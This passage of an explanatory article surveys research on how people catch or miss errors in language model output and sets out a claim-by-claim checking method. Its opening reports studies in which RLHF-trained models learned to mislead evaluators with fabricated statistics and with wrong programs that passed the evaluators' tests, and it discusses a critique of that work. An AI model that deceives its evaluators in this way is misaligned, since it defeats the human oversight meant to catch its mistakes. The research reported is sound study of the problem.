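The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their errors harder to notice. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which a reader could notice. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more relevant. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had fabricated the statistics. The trained model's wrong programs could also pass every test that a student wrote, while earlier ones typically failed the first. The evaluators had not become lazier, since the readers used their full three minutes both times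 and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on why the model learned to mislead people. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that the model rarely had enough information to answer, and they estimate that 86 to 88 percent of the examples were unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could reward arguments for sounding right but couldn't check whether they were correct, which left the model little to learn except persuasion.

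Chandna and colleagues reran the training for one of the three settings, general user preferences, with a newer model. They gave it and the reward model the full passages and had the newer model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward no longer increased while accuracy fell. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but the original pattern did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. According to the critics, the original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, but the 2024 paper doesn't mention it.

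The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. It weakens the finding about readers much less, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human experiment. People accepted more wrong answers when the arguments were more coherent and the invented evidence fitted better, whatever caused those changes. It is unknown how often current training has that effect, but even the critics consider the risk plausible.

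### Missing knowledge

Even a reader who isn't swayed by fluent prose can't recognise a wrong figure without some idea of the right one. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants estimated how likely a model's answer to a multiple-choice question was to be correct, then gave their own answer. They chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions, so the changes slightly reduced accuracy.

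When the researchers looked only at explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling which answers were likely to be wrong. But their own answers were no more accurate, because someone who knows that B is doubtful still doesn't know whether to choose A, C or D. Similarly, a reliable warning about the memo's car figure would give the analyst a reason to look it up, but she wouldn't learn from the warning that the figure should be 9 percent.

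People may also misjudge how much they know. On the available evidence, participants who rated their knowledge of a subject above 50 percent were no better at telling correct output from incorrect output than those who rated it lower. Because these were self-ratings, the result doesn't show that real expertise is no help.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, which can't get tired or bored. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked drafts with planted errors about company accounts, using a tool that displayed one line of the accounts at a time. Without any lookups it caught none of the errors. It caught 32 percent with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. This isn't direct evidence about people, but if a capable model that reads every word finds none of these errors without a source, closer reading alone is unlikely to help a person much.

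Omissions take the most knowledge to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that models reviewing a document with planted defects caught inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. The paper attributes the difference to the structure of the task, since a reviewer can look only for what it can name. The same reasoning applies to a human reader. Although the analyst can search for a claim about school attendance, she has no way to search for a qualification she has never heard of.

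### Anchoring on an answer already seen

Anchoring is the influence of a starting value on a later judgement. In the best-known experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Although the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, the median estimate was 25 percent after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent after it stopped at 65.

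A reader has more reason to consider a figure in a memo than a number from a wheel of fortune, so the memo's figure could well have a stronger effect on her estimate. If someone asked the analyst what share of households in the county had no car, she might think of her own street, the bus routes and the last census, and say 8 percent. When she reads 12 percent in the memo, she instead asks herself whether that sounds reasonable, and it does, as would 9 or 15 percent.

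The evidence for anchoring on language model output is weaker than this reasoning suggests. The 82 percent agreement that Steyvers and colleagues found could come from anchoring, but it could also come from people sensibly accepting the model's answer to questions they knew nothing about. Everyone in the experiment saw the model's answer before giving their own, so we can't separate the two explanations. A proper test would have half of the participants commit to an answer before seeing the model's, then compare how many in each group end up with the model's mistakes. If anchoring does matter, readers can weaken it by working out their own answer before they look at the model's.

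### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss something when it seldom appears. Most of the evidence for this low-prevalence effect comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an image of a bag. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reduced the share of images with a target from 50 to 1 percent, and misses rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

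One explanation is that when targets are rare, people set a stricter threshold for reporting them, so they see something odd and let it pass. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically reduces both hits and false alarms, as a stricter threshold would, and that people also give up the search sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on attention, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of trials. On this account, people miss a target because they never take it in.

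A stricter threshold could cancel the benefit of a better model. Suppose the new model leaves one false claim in the memo instead of two, and the analyst, who now finds errors less often, moves from the middle threshold in the earlier table to the high one. Her catch rate falls from 60 percent to 19 percent, so she still misses about 0.8 errors per memo on average, the same as before. That is a large shift in threshold, and nobody has shown that readers of model output make one of that size.

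It is also unclear how strong the effect would be at the memo's error rate of 5 percent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets at a prevalence of 10 percent or below. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who label data for AI systems, with individuals in one experiment missing over half of the targets at 10 percent prevalence. But *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players spotted 92 percent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time and only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. By those figures, the effect would be small at a rate of 5 percent.

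Someone who looks straight at a knife in one of these images can usually recognise it, but the analyst can read "12 percent" several times and see nothing wrong. The rarity of errors should therefore mostly make readers miss the ones that are visible on the page, such as the impossible total. With subtle errors, rarity probably has its effect later, when a reader who has found nothing in her last ten checks decides she needn't make another.

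Feedback may also affect whether readers miss errors. Psychologists have described an opposite tendency, prevalence-induced concept change, in which people start to count borderline cases as targets when clear ones become rare. Cox studies how feedback affects these shifts, as do Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Someone reading a memo rarely learns which errors she missed, so an experiment that tells people whether they were right after every image may be a poor guide to her behaviour.

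The comparison with screening is a good one in one respect, because a memo, like a medical image, stays in view until the reader moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts medical images with the signals in older vigilance research, which appeared briefly and vanished. Some misses in the laboratory are hasty responses that people correct when they get the chance, and a memo's reader has that chance because she can go back to the text.

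Flores Cruz (2026), in *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, asked participants to look for inconsistencies in AI-generated passages that appeared at 100, 300 or 600 words per minute. The slowest group had a significantly higher hit rate than the fastest. But speed had no effect on sensitivity, and the slow group was more willing to report an inconsistency in general. The extra hits thus seem to come mostly from a lower threshold for reporting, which also leads to more false alarms. A lower threshold is still useful where missing an error does far more harm than a wasted search.

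### Deference to a machine

Automation bias is the habit of taking a machine's advice without checking it independently. The idea comes from aviation, medicine and the military, where people work with autopilots, alarms and diagnostic aids. Okumura summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who argued that the habit arises because people with several tasks shift their attention away from the one the machine seems to be handling. They found the habit especially pronounced when people were under mental strain.

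That part of the account probably carries over to language models. An analyst with three memos due has the same reason to trust a draft as a busy pilot has to trust an instrument. In an experiment by Oliveira and colleagues, evaluators of model answers relied more on surface cues as their tasks became denser. Other parts carry over less easily. An autopilot performs one task, and its users usually have other instruments and a procedure for comparing them. A language model answers questions about bus fares, drug doses and contract law in the same confident tone, and the user may have no procedure for checking any of the answers. Okumura suggests that this breadth and the model's fluent explanations both make its advice harder to assess than a conventional system's.

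In another experiment, Flores Cruz tested whether readers miss more errors when they believe a machine wrote the text, as they should if they defer to machines as such. She attributed passages to a person, an AI system or nobody. The attribution had no significant effect on hit rate, sensitivity or threshold. In an exploratory analysis, reading comprehension and working memory did predict who found the errors.

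This is evidence that people don't automatically trust whatever a computer produces, at least when they know they are looking for errors. It is weaker evidence about the analyst, whose job is to finish a memo and who looks for errors only if she decides to. A machine's advice may reduce scrutiny by making the task feel finished, and a test that asks people to find errors would miss that effect. To measure it, researchers would have to compare people who use a model with people who do the same work by ordinary search. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the evidence to settle the question does not yet exist for chatbots that organisations provide to customers, patients or staff.

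## When people check, and what they do

Most people know that language models make mistakes. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70 percent of respondents said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2 percent said it never does. It is harder to measure how often this knowledge leads them to open a source, because people do most of their checking outside the program that gave them the answer.

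### What people say they do

Kelley and colleagues at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute asked people, in an open-ended question, whether they check results from generative AI, and if so why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a valid answer, 75 percent said they check at least sometimes and 24 percent rarely or never. Only 25 percent described comparing the results with other sources, usually through a search engine or links the tool supplied.

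More than 25 percent may consult other sources, since the question was open-ended and some people may have said that they check without saying how. The 75 percent may be too high, because some respondents meant that they read the output for grammar, tone or relevance, without comparing it with another source. All of these figures are self-reported, and people may remember being more careful than they were.

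Many respondents said they check just in case, or because they don't trust the tool, sometimes after it gave them references that didn't exist. Others check when the subject is important, when their employer requires it, or when a mistake would embarrass them in front of a client. People who don't check said their tasks were trivial, they trusted the tool, or checking would waste the time the tool was supposed to save. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one wrote. Another checked at first but stopped after a long run of results that seemed fine.

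*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) surveyed knowledge workers about similar habits. According to Kelley and colleagues, these workers reported checking output against cited or independent sources, but said that lack of time limited how critically they could think. Blanchard and colleagues note that reported critical thinking was lower among people with more confidence in the AI and higher among those with more confidence in their own ability at the task. The survey can't show that trust in the AI causes people to think less critically, because someone who gives a model an easy task has good reason both to trust it and to think less.

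### Sixteen researchers at work

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use language models for their own work. Each spent half an hour on a task they had already planned, thinking aloud, and then answered questions. The observers didn't tell them beforehand that the subject was checking, so they had less reason to put on a show of care. Seven factors influenced whether they checked:

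| Factor | What the observers saw |
|---|---|
| Type of task | People looking for literature examined sources closely. People summarising an unfamiliar paper often accepted the summary. |
| Importance of checking | Several put it off until they needed the information for their own writing. |
| Cost against benefit | Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without looking further. |
| Apparent accuracy | A clash with what they knew, or wording unlike the source's, prompted a check. Neat references reassured some and alarmed others. |
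| Trust in the tool | Earlier false references made people wary, while good experiences made them less willing to check. |
| Apparent relevance | Answers that opened by paraphrasing the question seemed to address it, even when the rest did not. |
| Consistency of the conversation | When answers drifted from the request, some people reread the whole exchange to find out why. |

Accepting a known inaccuracy can be sensible. One participant noticed that a summary named the model as GPT-4 when the paper had used GPT-4V, but she accepted the error because "it amounts to the same thing". She looked into where the paper's data came from, which was what she needed to know.

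Postponing a check is riskier. Six of the 16 put off checking until they wrote up their work, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that this moment may never come. By the time of the write-up, a claim may also have lost any sign that it came from a model. The analyst with the memo on free bus fares has her last chance to check just before she sends it to her director, when she is likely to have the least time.

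A successful check also made one participant less careful. She had received false quotations before, so she searched a paper for one from the model. She found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, decided that it was correct and didn't check the next two quotations. Strictly, the paper doesn't contain that quotation, because the model had joined two sentences to make it. Even an exact match would have been weak evidence about the others, because a model that invents a quarter of its quotations will pass a check of one quotation three times out of four.

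### How checks fail

The participants used several methods, often together, and most of the methods failed somebody.

One common way to check output was to ask the model for its sources, which at best gives the user something to check. A participant working in a new research area asked three times and received invented references in academic format, along with the same two links, which were only partly relevant. Asking the model to explain its output also had mixed results. One person asked a follow-up question to find out whether a paper mentioned a particular impairment, but another asked Copilot why it had called an example a deductive inference, got no clear answer and went back to a familiar paper.

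Others searched for a reference in Google Scholar to see whether it existed. Links sometimes led to a missing page or the wrong one, which left the reader unsure whether the model had invented the work or the link was out of date. Some then judged whether a source was reputable by its journal or its authors' records. This can rule out a blog post, but the model can still misreport an article from a respected journal.

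The most common method was to open the source and look for the claim. This was laborious, but it is the only one of these methods that would expose the memo's false statement about school attendance. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then searched for "mind perception" and found the passage. Others gave up searching because the model had rephrased the source or because they couldn't remember its exact wording. When a search fails, a reader can't tell whether the passage is missing or just worded differently, and so can wrongly reject a true claim.

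A label also misled a participant using ConsensusGPT, a research tool. He didn't want systematic reviews, so he discarded a paper that the tool's database had wrongly labeled as one. Although he distrusted the chatbot, he trusted the label beside it and lost a source that might have been useful.

Several participants compared answers from different models. One was reassured when Gemini and ChatGPT gave a "common answer", but two models may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. Another, who didn't trust ChatGPT's arithmetic, ran the calculation in a programming environment, which is a much stronger test because the calculation doesn't depend on any model's memory.

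A study of sixteen people can't show how common any of this is, and all of them were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, whose training stresses sources. Visani Scozzi and colleagues also acknowledge that having participants think aloud didn't reveal most quick decisions not to check. The seven factors therefore describe only cases where people thought about checking, and the analyst may read most of her 40 claims without thinking about it at all.

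### What logs and interviews add

Logs of real conversations capture some behaviour that people wouldn't mention in a survey. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's own model, from one week in January 2026. A language model recorded whether users did things like check a fact or question the reasoning. About 12 percent of the conversations produced an artifact, a finished item such as a document, app or piece of code.

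In those conversations, users gave more instructions but examined the result less. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format, but 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning. A briefing memo is an artifact, so the analyst might well spend several messages on its headings without asking about its car figure.

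Anthropic offers three explanations for the difference: the work may look finished, facts may matter less in these tasks, or users may check outside the conversation. For example, an analyst who copies the memo into a document and opens the census website leaves no record of this in her conversation with Claude. The difference could therefore mean that users are careless or that they check elsewhere.

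In an experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted plausible false information in a model's answers and logged how 77 people used the answers to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. Those who relied too heavily on the model often copied whole paragraphs without first trying to understand the task. Some hesitated over the false information but accepted it without checking.

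One reason may be that people don't know how to settle the doubt. For Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, an AI interviewer questioned 129 people who had enrolled in a course on using AI, most of them daily users. About half described checking Claude's output against something external, such as a document, a test, a colleague or another AI system. Lack of expertise was the most common obstacle among the 62 who named one, though Anthropic had expected it to be lack of time. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice about a garden. The participants were enthusiasts who volunteered to talk about their habits, so the proportion who check is probably higher than in the general public.

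### When a check is worth its cost

Most of these reasons fit a simple comparison of costs. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *L* the loss to the person deciding if a wrong claim goes through, and *c* the cost of checking. The check is worth making, for that person, if

*p* × *L* > *c*

Someone who checks only important work is responding to *L*, the harm an error would do. Someone who distrusts the tool is responding to *p*, the chance of an error, and someone in a hurry is responding to *c*, the effort of checking. Few people would do the calculation, but their habits imply rough judgments about these quantities. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that source citations help because they make checking easier.

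Suppose the analyst has corrected the memo's two conspicuous errors, but two of its 40 claims are still wrong, and checking a claim takes five minutes. If she can't tell which claims are more likely to be wrong, *p* is 5 percent for each. A check is worthwhile if an undetected error would lose her more than 100 minutes, since 5 percent of 100 minutes is five minutes.

That assumes the check always works. If it exposes a wrong claim only with probability *s*, the left side becomes *p* × *s* × *L*. An expert who would find nine errors in ten should check if the loss exceeds about 111 minutes, while a novice who would find three in ten should check only if it exceeds about 333. Lack of expertise therefore discourages people from checking, and the same people are less likely to notice an error by reading. This may be why the enthusiasts in Anthropic's interviews found lack of expertise a bigger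 obstacle than time.

The comparison goes wrong when somebody else bears the loss. Suppose the director approves free fares partly because of the false claim about school attendance, and the agency wastes 40 hours of staff time before anyone discovers the mistake. The analyst loses half an hour in an awkward meeting. At a 5 percent chance of error, the expected loss is two hours for the agency and 90 seconds for her. A five-minute check is well worth the time for the agency, but not for the analyst if she considers only her own loss.

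She could reach that result even if she cares about the agency's loss, because she can't estimate that loss if she doesn't know what the director will use the claim for.

Damage to reputation can shift some of the loss from an error back to the sender. Several of Kelley and colleagues' respondents check because they answer for the result or don't want to look stupid to their readers. But an error embarrasses the sender only if someone discovers it. Suppose exposure would be as bad for the analyst as losing four hours. If the director were certain to notice a wrong claim, a 5 percent chance of error would give her an expected loss of 12 minutes, and the check would be worth making. If he had only a one in ten chance of noticing, her expected loss would fall to 72 seconds. Fear of embarrassment therefore gives senders good reason to remove conspicuous errors but much less reason to look for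 subtle ones.

### Suspicion against random checking

Eleven percent of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they check what looks suspicious. This habit saves effort but directs checking toward conspicuous errors, which need it least. The first draft of the memo, with two conspicuous and two subtle errors among its 40 claims, can show how much this matters. Nobody has measured the relevant rates, so the example uses invented ones: a reader who relies on suspicion checks 80 percent of conspicuous errors and 10 percent of subtle ones, and a check exposes an error 90 percent of the time.

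On average, she finds 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44 of the conspicuous errors and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the subtle ones. Another reader ignores her own suspicions, checks a random 25 percent of the claims, and finds an average of 2 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.45 errors of each kind.

| Method | Errors found | Conspicuous errors left | Subtle errors left | All errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | 1.62 | 0.56 | 1.82 | 2.38 |
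| Random 25 percent | 0.90 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 3.10 |

Random checking takes ten checks. Checking on suspicion takes about as many if the first reader also looks up eight true claims that struck her as odd, and it removes more errors for the same effort. But three quarters of the errors it leaves are subtle, compared with half under random checking. The two subtle errors both survive 83 percent of the time when she checks on suspicion and 60 percent of the time when she checks at random.

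Which result is better depends on how much harm the surviving errors do. If every error does equal harm, checking what looks suspicious is better. Random checking is better only if a conspicuous error that reaches the director does less than about 27 percent of the harm of a subtle one. That is plausible for the imaginary city, which the director would notice himself. It is less plausible for a document that goes straight to the public, where a ridiculous mistake can be harmful too.

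The analyst can combine the two methods. She can remove the city and query the impossible total without opening a source. If she then uses all ten checks on claims picked at random from the other 38, about 1.5 errors remain on average, fewer than either method leaves alone. She could do better still by checking the claims the director's decision depends on instead.

### What experience teaches

To learn from errors when to check, people would have to rely less on an assistant that keeps giving wrong answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer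 in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how far the students still followed it.

In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the final conversation, 95 percent adopted the answer of an assistant that had always been right, and 61 percent adopted the answer of one that had always been wrong. Students in the second experiment got no such feedback, and the difference nearly disappeared, with 90 percent following the assistant that had always been right and 89 percent following the one that had been wrong four times in a row.

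Those final conversations concerned questions on which the students had little confidence. In a third experiment, the researchers chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. They also assigned students to feedback or no feedback at random. This is how many gave up their correct answer after a conversation:

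| | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The second row shows that without feedback, the assistant's bad record did not measurably protect people. The difference in that row is not statistically significant, so it isn't evidence that people prefer a bad adviser.

Even without feedback, the students were somewhat able to tell the assistant's true answers from its false ones. In the earlier conversations, which had no feedback and also concerned questions they felt sure about, they accepted 81 percent of its true answers and 48 percent of its false ones when it disagreed with them. But nobody confirmed that they had been right to reject the false answers, and they kept listening to the same assistant. Their trust started high, and evidence that the assistant had been wrong lowered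 it.

Jones and colleagues measured reliance rather than checking, since they told participants not to consult outside sources. They also instructed the model to persuade, which made it more insistent than an ordinary chatbot and, in the worst condition, far less accurate. But the shortage of feedback probably does carry over to ordinary use. People often ask a model about things they don't know, so they can't recognise its mistakes. When there is an outcome, it may come late and have many causes. If teenagers' school attendance doesn't improve under free fares, the director may blame the timetable, and the analyst may never hear about it.

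People respond to errors they can see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if they got the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

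Participants who had seen the tool fail five times bid only 6 cents less for a chance to use it than those who had seen it fail once. At the success rates they had seen, that chance was worth 20 cents less on average (25 cents rather than 45). Participants had to write their own descriptions, so they may have expected less success than the examples suggested, but that doesn't obviously explain why the gap between the groups' bids was so much smaller. Failures on easy diagrams also didn't reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. Participants thus paid some attention to how often the tool failed, but little to whether it failed on easy or hard diagrams. People who use a tool less may still check no more of its output when they do use it.

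People who learn that they missed an error sometimes change how they check. Anthropic's interviews included 18 accounts of such errors, and half of the people who gave them said they had changed how they work. Some now require Claude to quote its source before offering any analysis, and others approve each step of a long task separately. Dramatic failures are easier to remember than dull ones, so these accounts may overstate how often people learn this way.

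Checking is often the only way a person finds out about a subtle error, so someone who stops checking also stops learning whether she still needs to check. A short run of good results is a poor reason to stop, because if 5 percent of claims are wrong, ten checks will find no errors about 60 percent of the time.

Checking what looks suspicious also distorts a reader's picture of the model's errors. Over five memos like the first draft, the suspicious reader finds about eight errors, of which seven are conspicuous. She could reasonably conclude that the model's mistakes usually look wrong, though half of them don't. The reader who checks at random finds only four or five errors in her 50 checks, but about half of them are conspicuous, as in the model's errors overall. Her checks also give her a fair estimate of how often the model is wrong, which she needs to decide whether the next check is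 worth five minutes.

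## How to check an answer claim by claim

An analyst with one afternoon to check a 40-claim draft needs an order to work in. The table lists eight steps. Some are supported by experiments and others rest on common sense, but nobody appears to have tested all eight together.

| Step | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the text into claims | Contradictions between claims | Anything that is consistent on the page |
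| 2. Rank the claims by the harm a mistake would do | None directly | Errors in claims with a low rank |
| 3. Open the source and find the passage | Invented sources, misreported sources, outdated facts | Errors in the source itself |
| 4. Redo the arithmetic | Wrong totals, percentages and units | Correct sums based on wrong figures |
| 5. Test each "therefore" | Invalid inferences, hidden assumptions | Assumptions that the reader shares |
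| 6. Ask what is missing | Omitted qualifications and alternatives | Omissions that nobody involved would recognise |
| 7. Restore lost hedges | Claims stronger than their source | Overconfidence in the source |
| 8. Mark what stayed unchecked | None | All remaining errors, though the recipient knows where they could be |

### Splitting and ranking

A reader who confirms one sentence in a paragraph may accept the rest without checking, so she needs to check the claims one at a time. A student guide, the University of Geneva's *Assess GenAI output using "lateral reading"*, tells readers to repeat the check for every assertion. A single sentence can contain more than one assertion. For example, "A 2021 evaluation of free fares for teenagers found that school attendance rose" implies both that the evaluation exists and that it reached a particular result. The analyst should write down the result,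 because her director would rely on it.

She then ranks the claims by whether the director would decide differently if each were false. She can judge this without knowing whether a claim is true. She only needs to know what he will use it for, and she can ask him. If she ranked the claims by how odd they seem, the subtle errors would end up near the bottom. Education Week (2024) objects to a professor's advice that students should doubt anything that "sounds fishy", arguing that students know too little to notice.

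MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a guide for researchers, similarly recommends that literature reviewers verify the 20 to 30 percent of citations that the main argument depends on and spot-check the rest. Applied to the memo, this rule of thumb would mean checking 8 to 12 claims.

### Finding the passage

A working link proves only that a source exists. The analyst has to open the source and find a passage that supports the claim for the right year and place.

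Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 1,042 legal questions. For a sample of the written answers, they had another model classify every law cited and compared its grading with human experts' grading. About half of the citations were correct. The others named the wrong law or one that doesn't exist, and searching for the law's number would expose only the nonexistent ones. The models had no web access, so a product with search may cite more accurately.

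Turning a claim into a question before opening the source helps a reader check it. "What share of households in the county had no car in 2024?" works better than "Is it 12 percent?", because a page from 2014 that gives 12 percent could lead her to answer yes to the second. The first question also omits the model's figure, which helps her read the source without looking for that number.

An experiment by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gives this advice some support. It tested whether people and a model do better together than either does alone. More than 420 people answered questions that tested knowledge, reading of long texts and detection of deception. On fewer than 200 questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence in its answer was low, participants also worked with two kinds of help.

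In one condition, participants saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered wrongly, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Participants also tended to fixate on the first suggestion, even when the second was right. Their overall accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7 percent. They improved mostly by adopting the model's correct suggestions.

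In the other condition, the model split each question into smaller ones, people answered those it was unsure about, and the model combined the results. The gap between questions the model had got right and wrong did not appear. This would fit the idea that people contribute more when they work out an answer unaided, but Xu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what participants saw. When describing the method, they say people saw the model's proposed answers to the smaller questions, but when discussing the results, they say people worked without them. If people did see those answers, the missing gap needs another explanation.

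Splitting also didn't help on some tasks, such as judging whether an AI system was being deceptive. The model broke down the surface topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and included no questions about deception. A list of claims has the same weakness, because the analyst could confirm all 40 and not notice that the memo doesn't answer the director's question.

### Judging the source

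A user who has found the passage may not know whether to trust the organisation that published it. She can check by reading laterally, which means leaving the page to see what others say about its source.

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. In one task, participants had up to five minutes to evaluate each of two pages about school bullying. One was by the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members. The other was by the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that broke away from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites have an official-looking logo and a motto.

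The researchers scored people's conclusions about each site from 0 to 2. For the College's site, the fact checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. Most students thought the College was the more reliable of the two. One fact checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name, and had read about its origins and critics within another 80 seconds. The historians and students mostly stayed on the site and judged it by what they found there.

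The fact checkers were professionals, so an analyst who copies their method can't expect a perfect score. According to Stanford News (2017), some historians and students left the page but searched badly, omitting quotation marks when looking for an exact phrase or clicking on the top result. The fact checkers read through the list of results before choosing one.

*Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, a chapter by Laflen (2026), applies lateral reading to model output. A chatbot's answer has no publisher whose reputation the reader can check, so the reader has to start from the sources it cites, or find some if it cites none. The reader still has to look for the supporting passage, because the 2021 evaluation could come from an excellent university and contain nothing about attendance.

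Some evidence suggests that searching alone does little good. *The Decision to Verify* tracked the browsing of 199 people as they answered six questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and web searches did not predict higher accuracy. It also cites five experiments on false news in which searching made people 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. The browsing result may understate the value of searching, because people chose when to search and perhaps did so on the questions they found hardest. But the false-news experiments still give good reason not to stop at the first page that agrees.

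### Arithmetic and inferences

The analyst should redo each calculation in a spreadsheet, starting from the figures in the source. If she starts from an intermediate figure in the memo, she may carry over a mistake made earlier in the calculation.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, shows how a model can carry such a mistake forward. A small model, Gemma-4-E2B, received partly worked solutions to arithmetic problems with one intermediate number missing or wrong. It still reached the correct answer 97.9 percent of the time when a number near the end was missing, but only 34.5 percent of the time when a number there was wrong. Across all the solutions with a wrong number, it flagged a problem in only 34 percent. Larger models may do better, but a draft can contain a series of correct steps after a wrong one.

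For every "therefore", "so" or "which means", she can write out the premises and ask what else would have to be true for the conclusion to follow. For example, the prediction that free fares will cut traffic depends on an assumption about how teenagers travel now, which she can add to the list as a new claim and rank separately.

Some of these premises may come from the analyst herself. In another experiment, Madiraju asked for "the total in dollars" in a problem about a man called Jones that gave no prices. When the question included the detail that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it had no financial information. When the question instead included the detail that he sold each item for $3, the model answered $42 without objecting. Four small models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to object when the added premise was usable, like the price, than when it was useless,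 like the birthplace.

People normally accept the premise of a question in conversation, as Madiraju acknowledges, so it isn't necessarily a fault when a model does the same. But if the analyst asked for a memo on "how free fares improve school attendance", the false claim about attendance may have come from her request, so she should reread the request along with the draft.

### Omissions and hedges

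A list of the answer's claims won't include what the answer left out, so the analyst has to look for omissions elsewhere. She can read the paragraphs around each passage she opens, which often include the source's limitations, and ask what an opponent of free fares would bring up.

A list of common kinds of error may also help. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, the scientists noticed incorrect and incomplete answers on their own. A list of 20 error patterns then appeared to help them find problems they had overlooked, especially subtle hallucinations and faulty citations. The evidence is qualitative and comes from ten people.

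The best way to identify what an answer omits is to ask someone who knows the subject. In the same research, a model described how a set of microphones was tested. A model developer could see that the answer lacked detail, but a specialist could name the missing test, from which the engineers had learned the most.

Missing hedges are harder to notice. A source may say that ridership "may have risen", while the memo says that it rose. MIDAS warns that model summaries often make evidence look more consistent or more conclusive than it is, and suggests that reading the abstract usually reveals the difference. Abstracts also leave out limitations, so reading the results is safer for the claims at the top of the list. The analyst then edits the memo to match the source's level of certainty.

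Finally, she marks what she didn't check. MIDAS recommends keeping a running record of the tool, the task and the verification. For the memo, one line would be enough: "Claims 1 to 10 compared with their sources; the others not checked." It takes a minute to write, and a month later she can still see which figures she confirmed.

### The memo, step by step

The analyst notices Port Harlan while still listing the claims, and she finds the impossible total when she checks the arithmetic. She finds the other two errors when she opens the sources, provided she searches the evaluation for the word "attendance" and compares the year of the car figure with the year in the memo.

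How much of this happens in a shorter check depends on how the claims are ranked. The attendance claim belongs near the top because it is a reason to approve the fares. The pilot total does too, because the director would use it to estimate costs. The car figure is harder to rank. It suggests how many families depend on the buses, but if the director mainly cares about the budget, it could come eleventh and reach him unchanged. Port Harlan is a passing example of another city's policy, and someone who didn't know Ohio would probably rank it too low to check.

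These are rough time estimates, in minutes, based on five minutes per claim, the limit Wineburg and McGrew set for judging one website.

| Work | All 40 claims | Ten riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| List and rank the claims | 15 | 15 |
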